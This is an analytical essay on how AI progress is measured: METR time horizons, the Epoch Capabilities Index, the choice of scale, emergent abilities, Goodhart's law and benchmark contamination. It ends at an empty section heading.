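OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. These two points determine the curve. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of ln 4 = 1.39. From 25 to 137 minutes is log₂(137/25) = 2.45 doublings, so b = 1.39/2.45 = 0.565 and a = 0.565 × log₂(137) = 4.01.

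| Task length | Predicted success rate of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally about five times shorter than 50% horizons, and GPT-5's is 5.5 times shorter. The same curve would put its 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. For work in which one failure in a hundred is too many, the 50% horizon greatly overstates what a model can do unsupervised.

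It is also misleading to call a model with twice the horizon "twice as good". If a new model has the same b as GPT-5 and twice its horizon, the curve gives it a 64% success rate on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 50% for GPT-5.

A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length tends to succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found a similar pattern across 26 models. A model's repeated runs on the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if its chances depended only on the length of the task. Whether a given model can do a task therefore depends on more than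 how long the task takes people.

### From two seconds to 27 hours

GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 50 minutes in early 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months over those six years. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, the shape a speed explosion would produce.

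Growth then sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) put it at about 3.6 months and found that public models reached task lengths of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

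| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| Greenblatt, 2025 up to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The horizon rose from 50 minutes to 27 hours in about 20 months. This 32-fold increase is five doublings, or one every four months, which is close to METR's figure even though the tasks have changed. If the original trend of doubling every seven months had continued from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon in November 2026 would have been about six hours.

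*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, had already estimated growth of about 10-fold a year since 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing spending. Until then, developers could expand reinforcement learning much faster than their total computing power. As of November 2026, growth shows no sign of slowing, but the prediction could still come true in 2027.

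The newest horizons are also the least certain, because METR has had trouble finding tasks that are hard enough. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Having specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks twice would take 3,200 hours of their time. By March the leading models were solving most of the suite, and the results had become more sensitive to the method of analysis, as METR (2026) explained in a research note. Correcting one mistake in the curve fitting had just lowered estimates of recent horizons by up to 20%.

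In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast had been much too low. But the 95% interval for that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers 13 months of progress even at the current fast rate. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to her original forecast. METR had warned in May that its old task suite gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours, and it had added longer tasks by November.

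### Why a tenfold gain can be a small step

To conclude from the straight line on METR's logarithmic graph that ability is improving steadily, a forecaster has to assume that going from three minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced the logarithm of task length in METR's formula with a flexible function f, which can rise quickly in some places and slowly in others:

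ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b × f(log₂ t).

The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It turned out to be close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for a model. Increasing the length of task a model can handle from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

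To check that their curves did not just fit noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted them to four-fifths of the task families and predicted success on the remaining fifth. On average, their curves predicted better than a version of METR's curves on all 12 of their measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as those of GPT-4's generation.

This problem affects METR's graph less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian also scored each model's ability from its results across all the tasks, without converting the score into minutes. After rescaling, these scores are almost identical to METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match). The flat stretch covers only part of the suite, and METR's formula fits a straight line through it, so the published horizons work much like ability scores labeled in minutes. The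 labels are unreliable between 2 and 30 minutes, but the scores still rise steadily.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and their curves nearly coincide with METR's for the strongest models. The writer Gregory Lewis, however, argues that the exponential growth comes from the choice of scale. Nobody knows how f behaves for tasks much longer than a day. If it has another flat stretch there, horizons could rise sharply after a small gain in ability. If it becomes steep, the graph could level off while models keep improving.

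### Errors in the human times

METR's analysis treats the human time for each task as exact, even when it comes from only a few attempts or, for 29% of the tasks, from an expert's estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. If the human times are all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six to finish.

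The doubling time is much more robust than the horizon itself because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon that is wrong by a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast date by only 3.6 × log₂(2.3) = 4.3 months.

An error that varies with task length would change the slope of METR's graph. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people set the times for the harder tasks. Suppose the people who set the times for the eight-hour tasks work twice as fast as those who set the times for the one-hour tasks. The slower group would need 16 hours for the eight-hour tasks, so a rise in the horizon from one hour to eight would really be a rise from one to 16, or four doublings instead of three. The graph would then understate the speed of progress.

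### Tidy tasks and outside contractors

In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed the wrong people doing them. Both objections matter because many people who share the graph take it to mean that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

METR's own findings support much of this criticism. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. METR later found that models did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Measured task length also depends heavily on who does the task. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers.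 METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer who knows little about the project.

The best defence of the graph is that its slope seems reliable. Kwa and colleagues found that performance improved at a similar pace on the messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. The difference between contractors and maintainers may also be a constant factor, which would leave the slope unchanged. Measured against maintainers, a 27-hour horizon shrinks to between 1.5 and 5.4 hours, which would set the forecast back by 8 to 15 months at the current rate. This is a strong argument that the trend is real, but a weaker defence of forecasts about jobs, because even METR's messier tasks are tidier than most paid work. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out a much slower trend on the tasks that make up a software engineer's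 job.

When OpenAI employees delegate research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the company's agents finish 46% of them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. But OpenAI's researchers know their own projects well, and if that makes them 5 to 18 times faster than a contractor, it could explain the whole gap.

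*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a larger gap at a success rate of 80%. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those measured on real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam estimated the METR figures from Epoch AI's capability index, so some of the difference may come from the conversion.

Critics have also suggested to Naam that some of the delegated tasks were impossible. This would reduce an 80% horizon proportionally more than a 50% horizon. If one task in ten were impossible and GPT-5's curve described the other nine, the model's 50% horizon would fall from 137 minutes to 104, and its 80% horizon from 25 minutes to 11. If one task in five were impossible, the model could not reach 80% at any length. Impossible requests could account for part of Naam's gap. But they are also a normal part of work, and a good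 employee would notice the problem and ask about it.

### Tasks that no program can score

Work that a program can check is the easiest for METR to measure and also the easiest for developers to train models on with reinforcement learning. METR's time horizon could therefore rise faster than ability at work that depends on judgement. AI research includes plenty of such work, for example choosing which question to study next.

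For the November update, METR tried some tasks of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. By contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

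Models are getting better at the judgement tasks too. METR rated models' test designs "clearly below the bar" at first, but a year later it rated those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Two ratings a year apart don't give a growth rate, however, and these ratings have no natural unit like hours. Forecasters therefore can't yet extrapolate a trend to predict when AI will be good at choosing research directions. Matt Putz, one of METR's researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

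### Forecasting tasks and forecasting jobs

Growth on software tasks remains rapid with a different curve, different human times and, as far as METR has tested, messier tasks. Extending that trend a year or two is reasonable, with a wide margin of error. Kwa and colleagues used it to forecast that models would reach a 50% horizon of one month of full-time work, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, models would reach 167 hours in September 2027 if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, or in mid-2028 if it doubled every seven months.

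These dates are not forecasts of when AI could replace software engineers, let alone other workers. Even a month-long task, as METR defines it, comes with complete instructions and an automatic test, while most jobs involve dealing with colleagues or customers. Field studies of developers measure more directly how much AI helps with such work.

AI may also be far less capable in other occupations than in software. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A field with horizons 100 times shorter than those for software is 6.6 doublings behind, which is two years if horizons double every 3.6 months and almost four years if they double every seven months.

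In some fields, task length barely predicts whether a model will succeed. METR found little correlation between human time and AI success when models answered questions about videos. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time was also a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In such fields, a model might complete a task that takes a person a week and fail at one that takes five minutes, so even a very long horizon would not show which tasks it could take over.

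## What "exponential" means when the scale is a choice

METR's time horizon has grown roughly 10-fold a year since 2024, which makes a steepening curve on a linear scale. Over much the same period, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number per model, has risen in a nearly straight line, even though the two measures cover many of the same models.

People who count the transistors on a chip will get the same number, but there is no agreed unit of ability. Premise 3, that the scale supports statements about rates and dates, depends on what the units on these graphs mean.

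### Order, intervals and ratios

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales into four types, which *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) applies to AI. A nominal scale only labels things, like the numbers on football shirts. An ordinal scale puts them in order, like the finishing places in a race, where the gap between first and second may be an inch or a lap.

On an interval scale, equal steps along the scale represent equal changes in the thing measured. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same rise as going from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is just the freezing point of water. A ratio scale, such as length, hours or kelvins, has a true zero. In kelvins, 10°C is about 283 and 20°C is about 293, so 20°C is about 3.5% hotter.

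Each common claim about AI progress needs a particular type of scale. An ordinal scale is enough to say that one model is better than another. Saying that progress is speeding up requires an interval scale, because it means comparing the sizes of gains. "Ability doubles every seven months" requires a ratio scale, because moving the zero changes every percentage gain.

A test score is a ratio scale for the number of questions answered, but not for ability. A score of zero rarely means no ability, and the last ten questions may be much harder than the first ten.

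### How the index gets its units

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the ECI so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. Their formula is

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. With α = 1, a model scores 27% if its capability is one unit below the difficulty, 50% if the two are equal, 73% if it is one unit above, and 88% if it is two units above.

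The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a test whose questions are all about equally hard separates models sharply near that level and hardly at all elsewhere. A test with a wide mix of difficulties covers a wider range, but its results are noisier because it has few questions at each level.

Ho and colleagues chose the values of C, D and α that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each. The fit doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force capability to rise in a straight line over time.

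The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Adding the same constant to every C and D doesn't change the predicted scores, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. It calls the index linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

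That claim rests on the logistic curve. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(score/(1 − score)) = α × (C − D),

so equal gains in capability are equal gains in the logarithm of the odds. A rise from 88% to 95% then counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 73%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100%. On that line, the rise from 88% to 95% counts less than a third as much as the other. The line fitted about as well as the logistic curve (R² of 0.868 against 0.864), so the data give little reason to prefer either set of intervals.

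There is a more general problem, which *Artificiality's First Exam* traces to the psychometrician Frederic Lord. Any transformation that keeps the estimated abilities in the same order gives an equally valid model. For example, let A = e^C and B = e^D. The formula becomes

score = A^α/(A^α + B^α),

which predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. But when C rises by 0.55 a year, the rate Ho and colleagues found for the best models, A grows by 73% a year. No benchmark result could show whether C or A is the real measure of ability. *Position* (2025) makes the related point that ability, in models of this kind, is a parameter that the researcher's equation defines.

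Testers could get a more consistent unit of capability by using only benchmarks with the same slope. One unit would then multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark, much as 100 extra Elo points multiply a chess player's odds by 1.8 against any opponent. Elo is a nearly complete measure of chess ability because being good at chess mostly means winning games. A similar unit for AI would measure success on tests, but how that success relates to everything else would remain unknown.

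### The same models on two graphs

METR's formula for the time horizon has the same structure, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of C and the logarithm of the task's length in place of D. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their original scale predicts the horizon in minutes fairly well (R² = 0.85) through the equation

horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58).

If C rises by 0.55 a year, the horizon grows by a factor of e^(3.69 × 0.55) = 7.6 a year, doubling about every four months. The linear rise in C and the exponential growth in the horizon are therefore largely the same finding in different units.

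How large an improvement looks depends heavily on the units. On Ho and colleagues' scale, an early version of GPT-3 scored 1.01, GPT-4 scored 1.62 and GPT-5 scored 2.61, so the second jump was 1.6 times as large as the first. Many users thought the second jump was smaller. Gregory Lewis estimates that, in minutes of time horizon, the second jump was about 30 times as large as the first.

### Lewis's argument

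In August 2026 Lewis used such comparisons to argue that neither graph shows how fast AI ability is growing. He starts with the difference between what is measured and what people want to know. A maths test score, for example, measures success at the test's questions, which in turn is used as a sign of mathematical ability. Even if both links are loose, a higher score is still decent evidence of more ability, but the scores show how much ability has improved only if both links are almost exact.

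The index gets its intervals, and therefore the shape of its graph, from the logistic curve. Time horizons seem less arbitrary because minutes are a real unit, but Lewis found that the horizon is roughly exponential in the share of METR's tasks that a model completes, doubling with about every six additional percentage points. A plot of the raw share of completed tasks would be much closer to a straight line, with a bend in 2024.

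Lewis suggests that the exponential comes from how long people take to do tasks. The time a person needs may rise exponentially with a task's difficulty, and a less able person may take some constant multiple of the time an abler one takes. Psychologists have found roughly this pattern in how long people take to answer test questions. A tax return that takes a beginner ten hours might take an experienced accountant one, but few people would conclude that the accountant has ten times the ability. If human times work this way, steady gains in ability will produce exponential growth when ability is measured in minutes, for any test-taker, human or machine.

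Finally, Lewis asks what follows if minutes are units of ability. The time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. That gain of 426 minutes would then exceed all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On Epoch AI's index, the score rose from 149.97 to 154.98 between the same two models, about four months of progress at the recent rate.

The low end of METR's wide interval for Opus 4.6 is barely above the figure for Opus 4.5. At an 80% success rate, by Lewis's figures, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was only 40% as large as all earlier progress. The difficulty remains, because every doubling adds as much as all the growth before it, and at recent rates a doubling happens every few months.

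This last step relies on the intuition that one update to a model can't outweigh the whole history of computing. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion might accept that it can. The argument still shows that METR's graph is no evidence for exponential growth in ability unless the forecaster has a separate reason to measure ability in minutes. It doesn't support the claim that ability grows linearly, and Lewis doesn't make that claim.

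### Hours, money and agreement between measures

The best separate reason is that people buy labour by the hour. Someone deciding how much work to hand over before checking it cares about hours directly, whatever ability may be. On this view, a horizon that rises from five hours to ten really has doubled, and the comparison between the two Opus models shows how much more useful AI has recently become.

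Money is an even more practical unit. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) calls revenue a singularly important measure of what AI systems can do, and Lewis considers economic indicators the least bad of those available. But the value of a longer horizon depends on the work to be done. In an office where every task takes less than an hour, a rise from five hours to ten is worth very little. Where the important projects take a month, a longer horizon may also be worth little until it gets much closer to a month. So an exponential trend in hours doesn't show an exponential trend in economic value without a further argument about how value rises with task length.

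Another defence is that several measures agree. The index predicts log time horizons better than most single benchmarks, with an R² of 0.85 compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. Ho and colleagues refitted their model 100 times with random sets of benchmarks left out, and the yearly rise stayed mostly between 0.43 and 0.64. This is good evidence that models improve on many tests together and that the trend doesn't depend on a few of them. It can't show which unit is right, because the index closely tracks the logarithm of the horizon, and the horizon itself would track the index's exponential version, A, just as well.

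Some forecasts do not depend on the choice of scale. One is that time horizons, measured in hours, grow exponentially, which later measurements can confirm or refute. Models would take about nine years to reach a horizon of one month of full-time work if the horizon kept rising by as many hours a month as it has since early 2025, but less than a year if it kept rising by the same percentage. Measurements so far fit the second pattern much better.

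A forecaster who extends the straight line on the index and converts the result into hours will get a similar date. So forecasters can predict when concrete achievements will happen without solving the problem of units, but they need to solve it to say how much ability will have grown by then.

### Sudden jumps

A choice of scale can also make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. The paper listed dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23.

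The most instructive case is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, so a trend line through the results up to that point would have been flat. GPT-3's developers suspected that the design of the network or its training task was at fault. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute, later beat chance without the changes they had suggested.

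In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that most such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has 100 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. If the chance of getting each step right is p, the chance of completing the task is p^100. The table shows how the chance of completing the task changes as the error rate per step falls tenfold, then tenfold again.

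| Success rate per step | Success rate on the 100-step task | Steps completed at a 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.003% | 7 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 693 |

All three columns describe the same models, but the first looks like progress nearing its limit, the second like an ability that appears suddenly, and the third like exponential growth. Real agents can often notice and correct a mistake, so their success falls less steeply as tasks get longer, but the same kind of effect occurs.

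Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. They rescored the same answers by counting wrong digits and other symbols instead of marking each answer right or wrong, and the jump became a smooth improvement. They also wrote many more test questions and found that the small models' true success rates were low but above chance. A short test can't detect such low rates. A model with a success rate of about 0.003% would need almost 38,000 attempts on average for each success.

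On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the model's top choice is correct. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced new "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and thought it incomplete, partly because they also saw jumps on multiple-choice questions, which have no chain of steps. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that picking one option is also all-or-nothing. When they scored LaMDA by the probabilities it gave to the options, its jumps on these questions disappeared.

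Later work found cases where switching to a continuous score doesn't remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two large sets of exam questions. Accuracy and two continuous scores based on the models' probabilities began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small networks to add, varying only the random numbers used in training. The results formed separate clusters even under a continuous score, so thresholds in the scoring can't explain the clusters.

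The statistical test that Schaeffer and colleagues applied across BIG-Bench also misses some jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four successively larger models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Their emergence score of 8.5 is too low to count as emergent, though most people would call the last step a jump.

Scoring probably explains much of the 2022 list, but some real jumps remain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests a sensible standard: a jump should persist under a different score, different subsets of the data and different prompts, and researchers should be able to find a mechanism behind it.

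Even a jump that comes entirely from the scoring can matter in practice. A customer who needs the whole 100-step task done gets almost nothing from the first model in the table and a useful assistant from the third. A forecaster who tracked success per step could have predicted the change, while one who tracked only whole-task results would have seen zeros until the change was well under way.

### Whether cheaper models catch up

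Fogelson and colleagues show that the choice of scale also decides whether developers with small budgets ever catch up with the leaders. They compare a leading developer, whose effective compute grows by a factor b each year, with a follower whose compute grows by a smaller factor a. The follower spends the same amount every year and gains only from better chips and algorithms. If P(C) is performance at effective compute C, and both start from C₀, the gap after t years is

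P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀).

They call a metric "meek" if this gap always shrinks to zero in the long run, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Every metric with a maximum is meek, because both developers eventually get close to the maximum. Under a mild technical condition, a metric without a maximum is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C). Few measures that people care about grow that slowly.

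In the 100-step task, for example, suppose both developers start with an error rate of 10% per step. The leader's rate falls tenfold each year, and the follower's falls tenfold every two years.

| Year | Success on the 100-step task, leader and follower | Steps at a 50% success rate, leader and follower |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% and 37% | 693 and 69 |
| 4 | 99.9% and 90% | about 69,000 and 693 |
| 6 | almost 100% and 99% | about 6.9 million and 6,900 |

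On the fixed task, the gap shrinks from 54 percentage points to one, while the leader's advantage in task length grows from 10-fold to 1,000-fold. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who would care about different columns. One checks an agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time, so this engineer will eventually see little reason to pay for the best model. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project and will always benefit from a better model.

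Chess has already reached this stage. A cheap smartphone can beat the world champion, so a follower who only needs to do that has caught up, though larger computers still play better. The same distinction affects policy. Restricting a country's access to chips would only delay it where a fixed level of ability is enough to do harm, but could hold it back for much longer where a lead in ability is what counts. The gap can widen in the short run even on a metric with a maximum, so early data may not show which case applies.

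Their mathematics also allows a rough check of whether better pretraining explains the fast growth in time horizons. If each step succeeds independently, the horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate per step. Under the standard scaling law, halving that error rate takes about 90 times the training compute. Effective compute has been growing roughly 15-fold a year (5-fold from compute and 3-fold from algorithms), which would double the horizon about every 20 months. METR has measured doubling times between 3.6 and 7 months. Better pretraining alone is therefore much too slow to explain the trend. This fits other evidence that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning caused much of the growth.

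### The apparent acceleration of 2024

The problem of units matters most for the claim that AI progress sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 after that, 1.95 times as fast. But when they ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

Epoch AI tested the claim more thoroughly in April 2026. It fitted eight kinds of curve, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to the early part of each record and checked how well they predicted the results of later models. On three of four measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), a single straight line did worse than curves that allow for acceleration. The best fit was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started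 higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves predicted nearly as well, so the size of the acceleration is uncertain.

WeirdML V2 was the exception. Epoch AI also cautions that the other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, so the acceleration may not extend to other areas.

Lewis's alternative explanation is that the tests changed along with the models. Benchmark designers published many new tests from 2024 on, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models are good at these, so the meaning of "general capability" on the index may have shifted toward their strengths. The new benchmarks also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones.

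A similar change happens within METR's task suite, where the shortest tasks are single actions and the longer ones require many in a row. As with the 100-step task, small gains on each action produce large gains in the success rate on long tasks. Lewis finds that progress speeds up at about the point where models go from solving the short tasks to solving the long ones. If he is right, the index and the time horizon are distorted in the same way, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

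Steeper benchmarks alone should not distort the index, because it estimates a slope for each benchmark and adjusts for it. The adjustment could be too small, however, because the fitting procedure pulls the slopes toward zero. Lewis finds that without that pull, the newer benchmarks are about twice as steep as the older ones. If the true ratio of slopes is 2 and the index uses 1.5, it would overstate recent gains by about a third. This rough estimate falls well short of the near doubling that Ho and colleagues found. Explaining the rest would require the logistic curve to be badly wrong or the tests to measure a different mix of skills.

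The models' ranking is also some evidence of a real change, and it doesn't depend on the choice of units. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 came out in December 2024. GPT-4.5, the best non-reasoning model on Epoch AI's index, came out ten weeks later but scored five points lower. The 90% intervals of the two scores don't overlap, so something other than ordinary progress put o1 ahead.

This doesn't answer Lewis's point about the mix of skills, since a different set of tests might have put GPT-4.5 first. A real acceleration in mathematics and programming seems more likely than not, while the evidence for one in general ability is weak. A single set of tests easy enough for the models of 2023 and still hard enough for those of 2026 would help settle the question. WeirdML V2 is the closest of the four measures, but it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

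## Why scores can rise faster or slower than ability

Even when everyone agrees on the scale, a test score can misstate how well a model does the kind of task on the test. Premise 4, that ability on tests carries over to real work, then fails before any comparison with real work. Some scores are too high because developers train or select models for high scores. Others are too low because the test has faults or the testers didn't get the model's best performance. As with METR's human times, such errors matter most to a forecaster when they grow or shrink over the years, because they then change the slope of the trend.

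### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen.

The regressional variant requires no bad behaviour. A score is partly ability and partly noise, such as lucky guesses, so anyone who picks the highest scorer also selects for luck. If M is the score, G is ability, and M = G + noise, with ability and noise independent and normally distributed around zero, then

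expected G = M × var(G) / (var(G) + var(noise)).

When ability and noise have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so a score two units above average implies ability only one unit above average. When the variance of ability is four times that of the noise, the same score implies ability 1.6 units above average. The top scorer is still the best choice, but it will probably do worse on the next test.

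In the extremal variant, the relationship between score and ability changes at extreme values. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from genetics to international law, contain errors. Up to about 93%, a higher score generally means more knowledge. Above that, a model gains mainly by matching the wrong answers in the answer key, which it most likely knows from having seen the key.

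In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, someone raises the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. Knowing algebra leads to good marks on an algebra test, but a model that has memorised the answers can get the same marks without knowing algebra.

In the adversarial variant, people respond to the measure for their own purposes. A company that wants to top a public ranking may enter many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Similarly, a company under a limit on pretraining loss might adjust its training data to stay within the limit.

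### Test questions in the training data

Developers train models on enormous amounts of public text, which includes many published tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for this contamination in pretraining-only versions of four models with published weights. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a new question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake in the original, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. DeepSeek's V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of GSM8K.

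When the researchers marked every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. This correction is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. A gentler correction is to score only the questions ERNIE did not reproduce. On GSM8K, these were 19.9% of the total. ERNIE's score there fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, so it must have answered about 86% of the remaining questions correctly (17.2/19.9). By this measure, memorisation added about five points. But ERNIE may have trained on the remaining questions too without reciting them, so the real inflation could be much larger.

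In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) developed a contamination test that also works on closed models. They applied it to SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are real bugs from public software projects. They count a task as contaminated if the model can complete distinctive snippets of the project's code and the repair was still in that code when the model's training data ended. When they removed the contaminated tasks, the ten best entries' success rates on tasks that take a person one to four hours fell by over 20% in relative terms. This drop shrank from 40% for 2023 to 5% for 2025.

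Contamination that shrinks over time makes progress look slower than it was. Suppose the best models solved 20% of the tasks in 2023 and 70% in 2025. If removing contaminated tasks lowers those scores by 40% and 5% respectively, the corrected scores are 12% and 66.5%, so success rose 5.5-fold instead of 3.5-fold. Some of the drop may occur because the remaining tasks are harder.

Exposure to the test is still common. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), researchers gave models only the label of a SWE-bench Verified task and a few details of the problem. Every model recalled something specific about more than 65% of the tasks, and part of the actual repair or its tests for more than 18%. A model can recall which file contains a bug without being able to fix it, so these percentages don't show how much the scores were inflated, but they are high enough to make the benchmark hard to trust.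 *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results because of contamination, and that Anthropic leaves out problems its models seem to have memorised.

### Choosing which scores to publish

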